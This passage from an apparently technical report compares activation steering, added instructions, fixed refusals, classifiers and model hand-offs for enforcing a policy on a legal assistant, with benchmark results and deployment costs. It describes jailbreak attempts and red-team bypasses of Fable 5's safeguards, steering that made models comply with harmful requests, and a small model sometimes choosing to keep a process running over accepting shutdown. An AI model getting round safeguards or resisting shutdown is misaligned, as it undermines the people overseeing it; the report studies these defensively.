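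Steering did less well on precise instructions about format, such as writing the answer in a set number of sections. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of instructions when they were given as a prompt and 71.9% with the best steering method. Part of the reason is that one vector can't express a number, because "two sections" and "three sections" need different behaviour. Several types of instruction had effects that a single direction could not reproduce at all. An exception in a company's policy, such as "unless the customer only asks for the deadline", is easy to add to an instruction, but there is no obvious way to add it to a vector.

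Prompting and steering together worked better than either alone on the format test. Single-layer PSR raised the share of instructions that Gemma 2 9B followed from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. A company that runs its own model could therefore add an instruction when the trigger fires and use steering to make the model follow it more reliably.

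Steering with ready-made features has also improved. These features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks each activation into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. SAEs averaged only 0.165 on AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that selecting and labelling the features better brings SAEs close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. LoRA itself averaged 0.615 on AxBench, well below prompting.

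### Side effects on other behaviour

AxBench scores how good each answer is, so it can't show whether a vector for one behaviour also changes others. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small open models to comply with harmful requests, make fewer things up, or show less bias. They then tested the models on 17 datasets covering these behaviours and others, such as flattery, reasoning and political views.

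They measured side effects with a number they call entanglement, the root mean square of the changes on every dataset outside the target behaviour:

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

Suppose steering leaves three other tests unchanged and shifts a fourth by 20 points. The entanglement is √(400/4) = 10. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones with the same total. It also removes the sign, so improvements count as side effects too.

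Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement always below 2%. Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, and the worst drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering a model to comply with harmful requests also made it flatter users more and try harder to prolong conversations. Some shifts went in opposite directions on different models, as when steering against made-up answers made Gemma more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning. Many papers on steering report only reasoning tests, and a developer who ran only those tests would miss these changes.

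Steering did not always improve the behaviour it targeted. To weigh the benefits against the side effects, Siu and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the entanglement. On Gemma, four of the five methods had a negative ratio for made-up answers, which means that steering made this behaviour worse.

The researchers also tried a gate based on CAST, which reduced the side effects but didn't remove them. For harmful requests, the gated version kept the full effect of unrestricted steering on all three models and caused much less unintended change. The gate did badly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, so it fired too often. Even with the gate, steering Llama away from contradicting its source material left it partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements.

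These results are only an indirect warning for the legal assistant. In the tests on harmful requests, the researchers steered towards compliance, and a vector for refusal may have different side effects. They also compared steering methods only with one another, so they did not measure whether a system prompt that tells a model to avoid made-up answers also shifts its political views. A fixed refusal has no such side effects, because the model's behaviour stays the same on every request that the trigger lets through.

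### Tests of complete gated systems

Researchers have recently built several systems that combine a trigger with steering, and have measured each system as a whole. One of these, DSAS by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, uses a simple classifier at each layer to estimate how much the current activation resembles those from undesired text. This estimate is the gate g for that token. The classifier needs few examples. The researchers used 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones.

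The DSAS paper tested DSAS on prompts designed to provoke toxic language. To limit damage to the model, it set each method to the strength that left the least toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on the MMLU exam by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of toxic output that remained.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
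|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Simple vector, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Simple vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

MERA sets steering strength by an activation's distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation meant to leave harmless inputs unaffected. With the same simple vector, adding the DSAS gate removed 23% to 37% of the toxicity that always-on steering left. On the largest model, however, four other combinations of DSAS with a steering method did worse than CAST, leaving 12.8% to 14.8% toxicity.

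The main comparison contains only steering methods, with no prompt, filter or second model. A filter that withholds any answer a toxicity classifier flags would have been a simple alternative to include. To be fair, the comparison would need a filter built on a different classifier from the small one the researchers used to score toxicity. With the same classifier, measured toxicity would fall to zero by definition, which would be little evidence about real toxicity.

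CAST and DSAS select when to steer but then change every number in the activation, while *GAPS* also selects which numbers to change. It excludes those that don't reliably differ between toxic and harmless text. At each token, it changes a remaining number only if the current value is more typical of toxic text than of harmless text. If a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with the same spread in both, GAPS changes it only when it is above 1.

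On Gemma 3 4B, the unsteered model produced toxic text 6.52% of the time. DSAS alone reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS to 0.48%, within the same kind of limit on damage. With CAST as the first gate, GAPS lowered toxicity from 3.70% to 2.14%. The gain was smaller on Qwen 3 1.7B, where the output was still toxic 2.32% of the time with DSAS and GAPS. The researchers picked each steering strength after seeing the test scores, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

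GAPS was much less effective at removing a subject. When the researchers steered the models away from seven everyday concepts, such as football and churches, DSAS with GAPS still left 53% of the original references on Gemma and 59% on Qwen. A company that must keep a subject out of its answers would need a more dependable method. Here too, the researchers compared it only with other forms of steering, not with a prompt, filter or second model.

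### When a fixed refusal would have done better

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) study the case where the objection to steering is strongest, because the wanted outcome is a refusal. They wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. In one, a supposed film producer wants to pass a backer's illicit cash through a crowdfunding campaign in small amounts. They revised the disguises until the unsteered model, Qwen 3.5 4B Base, gave a harmful answer to 90.3% of the requests.

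REINS switches off the SAE features that support the harmful answer while strengthening features that are active when the model writes a refusal. To find the features to switch off, it has to let the model begin its harmful answer and then trace which features contributed to it, so each steered request takes noticeably more computation than adding a fixed vector.

Steering every request reduced harmful answers to 26.3% but also changed 26.4% of outputs unrelated to safety. Ding and colleagues then added a gate that compares the prompt's features with a stored pattern for harmful requests. With the gate, the rate of harmful answers was almost the same, at 26.7%, but only 0.1% of the unrelated outputs changed. Scores on two knowledge tests returned to their original level.

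The main comparison was again with other ways of steering with SAE features, but the published figures allow a rough estimate for a fixed refusal behind the same gate. Steering all the time lowered harmful answers by 64 points and raised refusals by 60 points, to 63.7%. Adding the gate made the drop in harmful answers 0.4 points smaller and lowered the refusal rate to 62.7%. If the requests that the gate missed were typical, it missed about 1% to 2% of harmful requests. A fixed refusal would have stopped all the others, so about 1% or 2% of requests would have received harmful answers, compared with 26.7% with steering.

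The fixed refusal would also have blocked few harmless requests, since the gated system refused about as many harmless versions of the same requests as the unsteered model did. For this purpose, most of the remaining harm came from the choice to steer rather than return a fixed refusal. The result may differ for a model trained to chat. This one is a base model, which rarely refuses anything and is therefore harder to steer into a coherent refusal.

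*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) shows the same problem even more clearly in a smaller study. A very small model was given imaginary scenarios in which someone is about to shut down a computer process, and it chose between accepting the shutdown (STOP) and keeping the process running (KEEP). A classifier on the activations first checked whether the scenario was about a shutdown. If it was, and the model preferred KEEP, the software tried up to five steering strengths and used the smallest one that changed the answer to STOP without pushing too much probability onto invalid answers.

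In the final test, the classifier caught 75% of the shutdown scenarios, and 90% of the scenarios it flagged were about shutdown. Davaripour presented every scenario twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and steering could have helped in 84 of the resulting cases. It changed the answer in 2. In both, the model had already chosen STOP when the answers were in the other order, so the steering mostly corrected an inconsistency. No answer changed in the 96 scenarios about other subjects, even though the classifier wrongly flagged 8 of them.

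Davaripour did not compare the method with an added instruction or a fixed answer. To check whether steering worked, the software must already store which answer means STOP, so it could simply have returned that answer. Steering raised the number of STOP answers from 76 to 78 out of 192, while returning STOP whenever the classifier fired would have raised it to 160. Returning STOP would also have given a meaningless answer in the 8 scenarios that the classifier flagged by mistake. The check on the steered output prevented any harm in those scenarios, and a developer can apply such a check to any action.

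### Prompts and filters on the same attacks

Luo and Han directly compared prompt changes with blocking. They tested 15 defences against attacks that try to make a model answer harmful requests, using representative attacks chosen from a set of 19. Some of the defences change the prompt, for example by adding a reminder to behave safely, and others use classifiers to block the request or the answer. Luo and Han measured the drop in successful attacks on two older models. On three others, they measured usefulness, defined as how often a judge preferred the defended model's answers over a reference model's on ordinary requests.

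| Defence | Fewer successful attacks | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Best pair of prompt changes | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Best single classifier on the request | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Best single classifier on the answer | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Two classifiers on the request and two on the answer | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two on the request, a reminder, and three on the answer | 97.4% | −9.2% |

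Blocking was much more effective against deliberate attacks than changing the prompt, and it didn't reduce usefulness any more than changing the prompt did. This supports the claim that determined users can override written instructions. But the reminders were general and present in every conversation, so the result is weaker evidence about a specific instruction that appears only when a trigger fires. It is also less relevant to the legal assistant, because most of its customers aren't trying to trick it.

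The loss of usefulness mostly disappeared on newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, the largest combination stopped every attack in the test and raised usefulness by 1.4%. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it stopped 96.3% of attacks and lowered usefulness by 0.5%. But adding layers has diminishing returns. Despite its much longer delay, the largest combination reduced successful attacks on the older models by only about three percentage points more than the four classifiers did.

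Luo and Han left steering out because they considered only defences that work without access to the model's weights, so their results don't show whether steering would have stopped the attacks that got past the reminders.

Abdulkadir ran a smaller test of the same two actions on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with every combination of four safety instructions and three filter settings. Instructions alone did almost nothing against jailbreaks, which succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Filters also seemed to help little, with jailbreaks still succeeding about 90% of the time.

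That figure is probably misleading. The same classifier was both the filter and the judge, and it scored each answer together with the request. One filter setting replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal. If the judge used the same threshold, the remaining "successes" must have been refusals that the classifier flagged because of the request's wording. A test of blocking needs a separate judge that can recognise a refusal.

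### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares steering, a prompt, a refusal and another model using the same trigger. The tests of gated steering compare it with other kinds of steering, and the tests of prompts and filters don't include steering. There is least evidence on how steering compares with handing the input to another model, because no study discussed in this section includes a second model.

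The experiment would not be difficult for a company that runs its own model. For the legal assistant, the company would fix one trigger with one threshold, run it once over a large set of messages and record where it fires. It would then try each action on the flagged messages: a steering vector, an added instruction, a fixed refusal and a hand-off to a second model instructed to decline individual advice. The other messages need no new answers because their answers are the same in every version. Since the trigger's decisions are also the same, any difference between the versions must come from the action.

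Three more versions would make the result more useful. The first keeps the rule in the system prompt all the time, with no trigger, to show whether the trigger is worth having. The second combines the instruction with steering, because that combination did best in Heyman and Vandeputte's format test. The third steers with a vector trained to imitate the instruction, because a plain difference of averages would understate how well steering can work.

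The messages should include requests for advice on the customer's own case, general legal questions that resemble them, ordinary questions about orders, and mixed messages like the one about the deposit and the delivery address. For part of the test, the researchers should replace the trigger's decisions with correct ones to show how well each action works when detection is perfect. They should also make the trigger fire on harmless messages to measure how much of a useful answer each action destroys. The earlier table of lost answers had to assume this loss for the prompt change and the hand-off.

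Judges who don't know which version wrote an answer would record whether it gives individual advice and whether it deals properly with the rest of the message. The software would record the delay and the cost. To test resistance to pressure, a simulated customer would keep asking for individual advice over five more turns. The trigger would stay on during those turns, so that only the action could fail. Each version should get the same amount of tuning, on messages that don't appear in the final test.

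The number of messages needed is modest. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one at the usual level of significance, the researchers need about 430 flagged messages for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

For the legal assistant, steering would have to work better than the added instruction in the conversations with a persistent customer, and the steered model would have to answer the delivery question just as well. If steering only produced more refusals, the fixed message would still be the better choice.

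## Running and maintaining each design

Only a company that runs its own copy of a model could carry out that experiment or use gated steering day to day. A company that rents a closed model only sends and receives text, so it can't test or change the model's activations. The software developer Goedecke points out that only OpenAI can identify or expose steering vectors for GPT-5.5. A provider can sell this kind of access, but customers depend on the provider to keep offering it. Goodfire's customers lost their access when the company retired its interface in February 2026.

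A system prompt, a text classifier, a fixed refusal and a hand-off need only an ordinary text interface, so the company can build them with any provider and keep them if it switches.

Providers also run their own triggers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) describes a version of its probe-and-classifier cascade for detecting cyberattacks. Customers can't change the probe's threshold or train it to detect legal questions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes such safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate.

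### Serving software

A company that has the model's weights still needs software that can steer while serving many customers. The CAST demonstration uses *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a toolkit built on the Hugging Face library, which researchers commonly use for experiments. Companies more often serve models with faster programs such as the open-source vLLM. Standard vLLM doesn't let developers alter a model's internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an IBM plug-in that lets them do it.

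Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has had a built-in way to read activations, but it is meant to help train other models. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that it saves the prompt's activations to a file. For an 8,192-token prompt and four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, the file takes up 268 megabytes (8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes). A trigger needs only one score from those numbers, so it makes more sense to compute the score on the graphics processor and discard the activations.

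A plug-in can do this, but it needs upkeep because it depends on parts of vLLM that change. Before the built-in method existed, Schmitt-Ulms's project patched vLLM's internals, which created a large maintenance burden and required turning off features such as the reuse of cached text. IBM's plug-in also attaches differently to vLLM versions 0 and 1.

Batching complicates steering because a busy server runs many customers' requests through the model together, and only some of them need steering. If a batch contains the deposit question, a delivery question and a question about returns, the software must set the gate to 1 for the first customer's tokens and to 0 for the others'. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in published by the British government, does this by looking up where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch. An added instruction doesn't require this tracking because it is part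 of one customer's text.

### Measured throughput

Steering takes very few extra operations, but *On representation steering* warns that this doesn't necessarily make it efficient. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens per second a vLLM server produced with their steering tool. They used a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters and set the steering vectors to zero, so that the server did the usual steering work without changing the length of the answers.

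| Steering | Tokens per second, up to 128 tokens | Tokens per second, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 9,194 (−10.3%) | 7,244 (−4.2%) |
| All layers | 8,991 (−12.3%) | 7,074 (−6.5%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 8,307 (−18.9%) | 6,854 (−9.4%) |

Steering one layer slows generation almost as much as steering all 28, so most of the slowdown probably comes from the surrounding software rather than the additions themselves. The percentage slowdown should be smaller on a larger model, which does more computation per token. The choice of tool affects speed much more than the number of layers steered. On the longer texts, two older tools that don't use vLLM produced only 653 and 317 tokens per second with all layers steered.

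This test had no gate, and adding one makes steering harder to run quickly. To save time, vLLM records the operations in one forward pass and replays them without returning to the slower Python program between steps. The recording can't include ordinary Python code that tests an activation and then decides whether to steer. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that EasySteer's fastest mode supports simple vectors but not probes or conditional steering. More complex methods have to use a slower mode, which can reduce throughput by up to 39%.

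OrigaMI avoids this by putting both the test and the steering into the recording. One of its examples works like CAST, testing the activations at layer 12 and adding a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. Across nine methods of reading or changing a model's internal states, on models with 8 to 123 billion parameters, throughput fell by an average of 1.84%, and the CAST-like example was in the middle of the range. Running six methods at once reduced throughput by 9.7%. Blum and colleagues tested their own prototype, but their results show that gated steering doesn't have to be slow. A company would still need engineers who can install and maintain such software.

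Routing needs less specialised software than steering. A semantic router classifies each request by meaning and picks a model for it. The router runs in front of the models and does not change their internal computation.

### Cached text and compressed models

Cached computation can carry steering into requests that shouldn't have it. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the server divides text into blocks and identifies each by its tokens, the text before it and a few extras, which include images but not steering. Unless the plug-in adds steering, the server treats identical passages as interchangeable even if it computed one with steering and the other without.

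Within one conversation, this affects only one customer. The system prompt could cause a wider problem because every conversation starts with it. If the first conversation after a restart is steered from its first token, the server could store a steered copy of the system prompt and reuse it for every customer. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different interventions on requests that share cached text.

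Caching can also change what the trigger measures. The cache holds keys and values, not the activations that CAST averages, so the trigger may average over only the newest message. This could help it detect a legal question asked late in a conversation, but a threshold set on whole conversations might no longer work well.

One remedy is vLLM's "cache salt", a label that the application attaches to each request so that only requests with the same label share cached text. This works well if a text classifier determines whether to steer before the request reaches the server. A trigger inside the model fires too late, because the server has already looked up the cache. The developer could then steer only the answer, which leaves the system prompt unsteered, and change the label before the customer's next message. The server would then have to recompute the whole conversation, which takes the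 amount of work calculated earlier. Adding an instruction to the prompt avoids the problem because the server identifies cached blocks by their text.

Compressing a model also requires new measurements. Companies often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes the activations. In the CAST demonstration, a 4% drop in the dog story's score would have made the assistant refuse to write it. A developer should set the threshold using the compressed model that customers will use.

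### When the model changes

A vector or probe is specific to the model whose activations produced it. For example, Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5, which pays people to get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, included a private competition on Fable 5 and a public one on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Anthropic used the same text classifier for both but had to train a new probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data. It notes that the two systems are therefore not identical, so a result on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

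Other settings are just as specific to a single model. Ko and colleagues describe the configuration file for IBM's plug-in as "model-specific and task-oriented". Their example, which detects malicious instructions, lists 41 parts of one model's attention mechanism by layer and number. On another model, the same numbers would refer to parts with different functions. A new type of model can also require changes to the steering software, and OrigaMI's developers place the connections by hand.

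The examples can be reused with a new model, so the company should keep them. The developer runs them through the new model, computes new vectors, repeats the search for settings and tests the result. If the vector imitates a written instruction, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's method, the instruction can also be reused to guide the training of a new vector.

Dong and colleagues' results with Qwen3-8B suggest that a company can avoid rebuilding the trigger by running the probe on a small model that it never changes. It can't avoid rebuilding the steering vector this way, because the vector has to act on the model that answers.

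A written instruction works with any model, but its effect can vary. Anthropic simulated long conversations about sensitive subjects and measured how often each model behaved appropriately throughout. It tested the models both without a system prompt and in its consumer app, which has one.

| Model | Self-harm, no prompt | Self-harm, app | Child safety, no prompt | Child safety, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
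| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% | 89% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% | 92% | 85% |

Anthropic had revised the app's prompt before Fable 5's release to correct specific weaknesses, and it credits the prompt with the improvement on self-harm. Fable 5's gain on self-harm is well beyond the margins of error, which are as large as 14 points. Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse on child safety in the app, although the margins of error just meet. In a separate test, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.49% in the app. An instruction that works on one model therefore needs testing on the next, even though nobody has to rewrite it.

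When one model hands requests off to another, either model can change. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but by August it was passing flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A company that relies on the hand-off gets different answers to flagged requests after the switch, even if its own software stays the same.

### When the policy changes

Suppose the company decides that its assistant may tell customers about legal deadlines. The assistant should now answer "How long do I have to claim my deposit back?" but not "Should I claim it back?" If the rule is in the system prompt, the developer adds a sentence such as "You may state legal deadlines." The same sentence works for a text classifier that follows written instructions. But rewording doesn't always improve accuracy. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their language-model classifiers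 and found no significant improvement.

A probe, a condition vector or a trained text classifier needs new examples of both kinds of question. A language model can write them, as GPT-4o did for CAST, but someone should check the labels. The developer then retrains the trigger and chooses a new threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted error on examples used in neither training nor the final test. For the legal assistant, those examples would have to include questions about deadlines, or the threshold might suit only the old policy.

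This can take a long time when mistakes are dangerous. Anthropic spent several weeks on its biology classifier, rewriting the rules that define the category, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught harmful requests. The legal assistant would need the same steps but not as much care.

After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The company was also setting up a team to monitor reports of such bypasses around the clock. A defence against deliberate attackers needs this kind of continuing work whether its trigger reads text or activations.

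In gated steering, a developer can change the category by updating the trigger without touching the refusal vector, but changing the wanted answer means changing the vector. Suppose the company wants the assistant to explain the small claims process before suggesting a lawyer. With prompt routing, it can add that to the instruction. A steering vector made from generic refusals contains nothing about small claims, so the developer would need new examples. Even then, the assistant might not give the explanation in the right order, because steering is weak at precise instructions.

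### What to test again

After changing a trigger, a developer should test ordinary requests as well as those the trigger is meant to catch. When Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, it scored 54.8% on the software engineering test APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points lower than in June, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Its scores on other professional tasks hardly changed, so a company that tested only those would have missed the drop.

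Customers saw this drop even though the model version had not changed. Anthropic updates its system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, so a company that rents a model should repeat its tests regularly, not only when a new model comes out.

A new steering vector requires broader tests than a new fixed refusal, which needs little more than proofreading if the trigger stays the same. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that vectors built from contrasting examples consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. A vector meant only to change the assistant's tone could therefore weaken its safety training.

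Developers can easily automate a test that compares the steering server's answers while the gate is closed with those of the unmodified server. With random sampling turned off, the answers should match word for word, as they did for OrigaMI. A difference would suggest a software fault, such as steered text in the cache.

### What a log can explain

When the CAST demonstration processed the question about medical malpractice, it printed a similarity of 0.0352, a threshold of 0.038 and a note that the condition was met. This record shows the margin by which the trigger fired but not which words were responsible, because the score comes from an average over the whole message. A probe that scores each token can at least identify the passage with the highest scores.

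A text classifier can give a category or a written reason, which is easier than a score for an employee to use when a customer complains. Anthropic's interface returns a category when its classifiers block a request to Fable 5. If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the response also records the change of model. A written reason is still a model's output, however, and may not describe what caused the decision.

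Of the possible actions, a prompt change leaves the clearest record because the log can include the exact words added. For steering, the log should identify the model version, the vector, the layers and the strength. Neither record shows how much the intervention changed the answer. To measure that, the developer can rerun the conversation without the added instruction or vector, keeping everything else the same and turning off random sampling.

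A company that uses CAST could also save each request's average activation at the layer where the trigger runs. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, this takes about 8 kilobytes per request, or 8 gigabytes for a million requests. The company could then try a new threshold or condition vector on past traffic without rerunning the model. Because activations contain information about customers' messages, the company should protect them as carefully as the messages.

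| Part of the design | Who can run it | After a change of model | After a change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier with written instructions | Anyone | Usually keep it, but test again | Edit the instructions |
| Trained text classifier | Anyone with labelled examples | Usually keep it, but test again | Add examples and retrain |
| Probe or condition vector on the main model | Whoever runs the model | Rebuild from the saved examples | Add examples and reset the threshold |
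| Probe on a separate, fixed model | Anyone who can run a small open model | Keep it, but test again | Add examples and reset the threshold |
| Steering vector | Whoever runs the model | Rebuild it and choose a new strength | Rebuild it if the wanted answer changes |
| Added instruction | Anyone | Keep the text, but test its effect | Edit the text |
| Fixed refusal | Anyone | Keep it | Edit the message if necessary |
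| Hand-off | Anyone with access to two models | Test again if either model changes | Edit the second model's instructions or replace it |

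## What deployed classifiers with hand-off have shown

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has the best-documented hand-off in everyday use. It is designed to send dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only vetted organisations can use. Before the release, Anthropic tested how well its models could write attacks on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The hand-off therefore keeps most of the extra ability away from attackers, as long as it is triggered.

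At launch, the triggers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). By 11 June, Anthropic had added a visible hand-off for work on building frontier AI models, in place of a hidden safeguard.

For cybersecurity, the trigger is a cascade like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe screens all traffic, and a language-model classifier checks what the probe flags. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long agentic tasks, because large-scale abuse depends on them.

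### One trigger, several responses

In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request automatically, and the app tells the user which model replied. The developer API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a category as the reason, with no answer. Developers can turn on automatic hand-off in advance, or send the request to another model after the block. In some other Claude products, hand-off is always on, and the software records an event each time.

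A company that builds on the API has to plan for the block. Otherwise, a customer who asks the legal assistant about compensation for a chemical leak might get an error message, even though the company's own trigger worked correctly.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performs essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

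A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's earlier probe-based system flagged. If a typical session had 20 requests, each equally likely to trigger the safeguards, a rate of 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the earlier rate. Some increase was inevitable because the new triggers cover a much wider range of requests.

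The average also hides large differences between users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or security and every one of them led to a hand-off, the overall rate would still be under 5% as long as the trigger fired in fewer than 1% of the other sessions. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*, a security company's account of using the model, complains that most office workers would hardly notice the 5%, but that for people in security those sessions are their job.

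The figure also combines correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. Anthropic could have published a breakdown by subject or by type of customer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged this general weakness of the company's safety reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

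### How well the trigger catches attacks

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Anthropic ran each flaw ten times, for 410 episodes of up to 300 turns each. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns.

This is a very high detection rate, but nobody in the test was trying to hide the purpose of the work. The testing company 10a Labs found that the classifiers responded to suspicious words and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. The 27 turns matter because a trigger that needs time to recognise a pattern can still stop an attack that takes hundreds of steps, but would be useless for the legal assistant, where the model can do the harm in its first sentence.

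Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tried to get each model to complete short offensive tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try another approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Fable 5 is the most capable of the three at this kind of work, so the attacker's low success rate against it must come from its safeguards or its training to refuse.

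Human attackers did not do much better in a bug bounty that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan. By 5 June, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Two succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all of the forbidden tasks. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition succeeded.

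These totals may overstate the safeguards' strength. The public competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, but a real attacker with a developer account could do both.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers found a way to get the model to answer single questions about offensive cybersecurity. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a longer task, but could not reliably get it to complete one. The Institute described these results as interim and warned against comparing Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models based on how long the testers took. Still, specialists found more in a few days than the public did in 100,000 attempts, so the number of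 failed attempts is a poor measure of safety.

All of these tests measure the trigger. The hand-off limits what an attacker gets after the trigger fires. Anthropic argues that because the classifiers fired consistently on its cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them and gives attackers no additional help. This argument doesn't hold for requests that the trigger misses.

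The record also can't show how many real attacks the design prevented. To measure that, Anthropic would have to compare similar groups of users with and without the safeguards. Mythos 5 users have fewer safeguards, but Anthropic vets them, so they are not a fair comparison. When the classifiers flagged a request, developers using the API received a block by default, while app users received an answer from Opus 4.8. These two groups use the model for different things, so comparing them wouldn't give a reliable answer either. The hand-off is clearly more useful to an innocent customer than a refusal, but the record doesn't show whether it is as safe.

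### Harmless questions by subject

An outside test gives a rough idea of where the false positives fell. The anonymous and undated *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 questions from the MMLU exam, 15 from each of eight subjects, and asked for only the letter of the right answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 through the same software, which shows that the test setup did not cause the blocks.

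| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about what happens to a population of giraffes when a change in the environment favours the tallest, and another about how long the body takes to restore its energy stores after intense exercise.

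With only 15 questions per subject, small differences such as the gap between high-school biology and virology could easily be due to chance, and a subject with no blocks could still have a true block rate as high as 18%. But the difference between the life sciences and the other subjects is far too large to be due to chance.

The trigger seems to have detected biology as a subject, much as the legal trigger in the CAST demonstration detected law. Anthropic has since explained that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because harmful research can look like ordinary research and a mistake could be catastrophic. Most of these blocks were therefore correct by Anthropic's definition at the time. That definition was too broad, and a more accurate classifier trained on it would still have blocked the queries about giraffes.

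None of the questions about computer security were blocked, perhaps because the cybersecurity trigger is meant to detect practical work and these questions test knowledge. Harmless programming may still have been interrupted.

The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and each block appeared as an error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. According to the study, when one AI agent directs several others, a single such error can stop the whole job. An automatic hand-off would avoid this, but only on products where it works and is switched on.

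### Benchmarks that mixed two models

The hand-off also made it hard for independent organisations to measure how good Fable 5 was, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In Claude Code, the answer did not show that the model had changed. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done the work.

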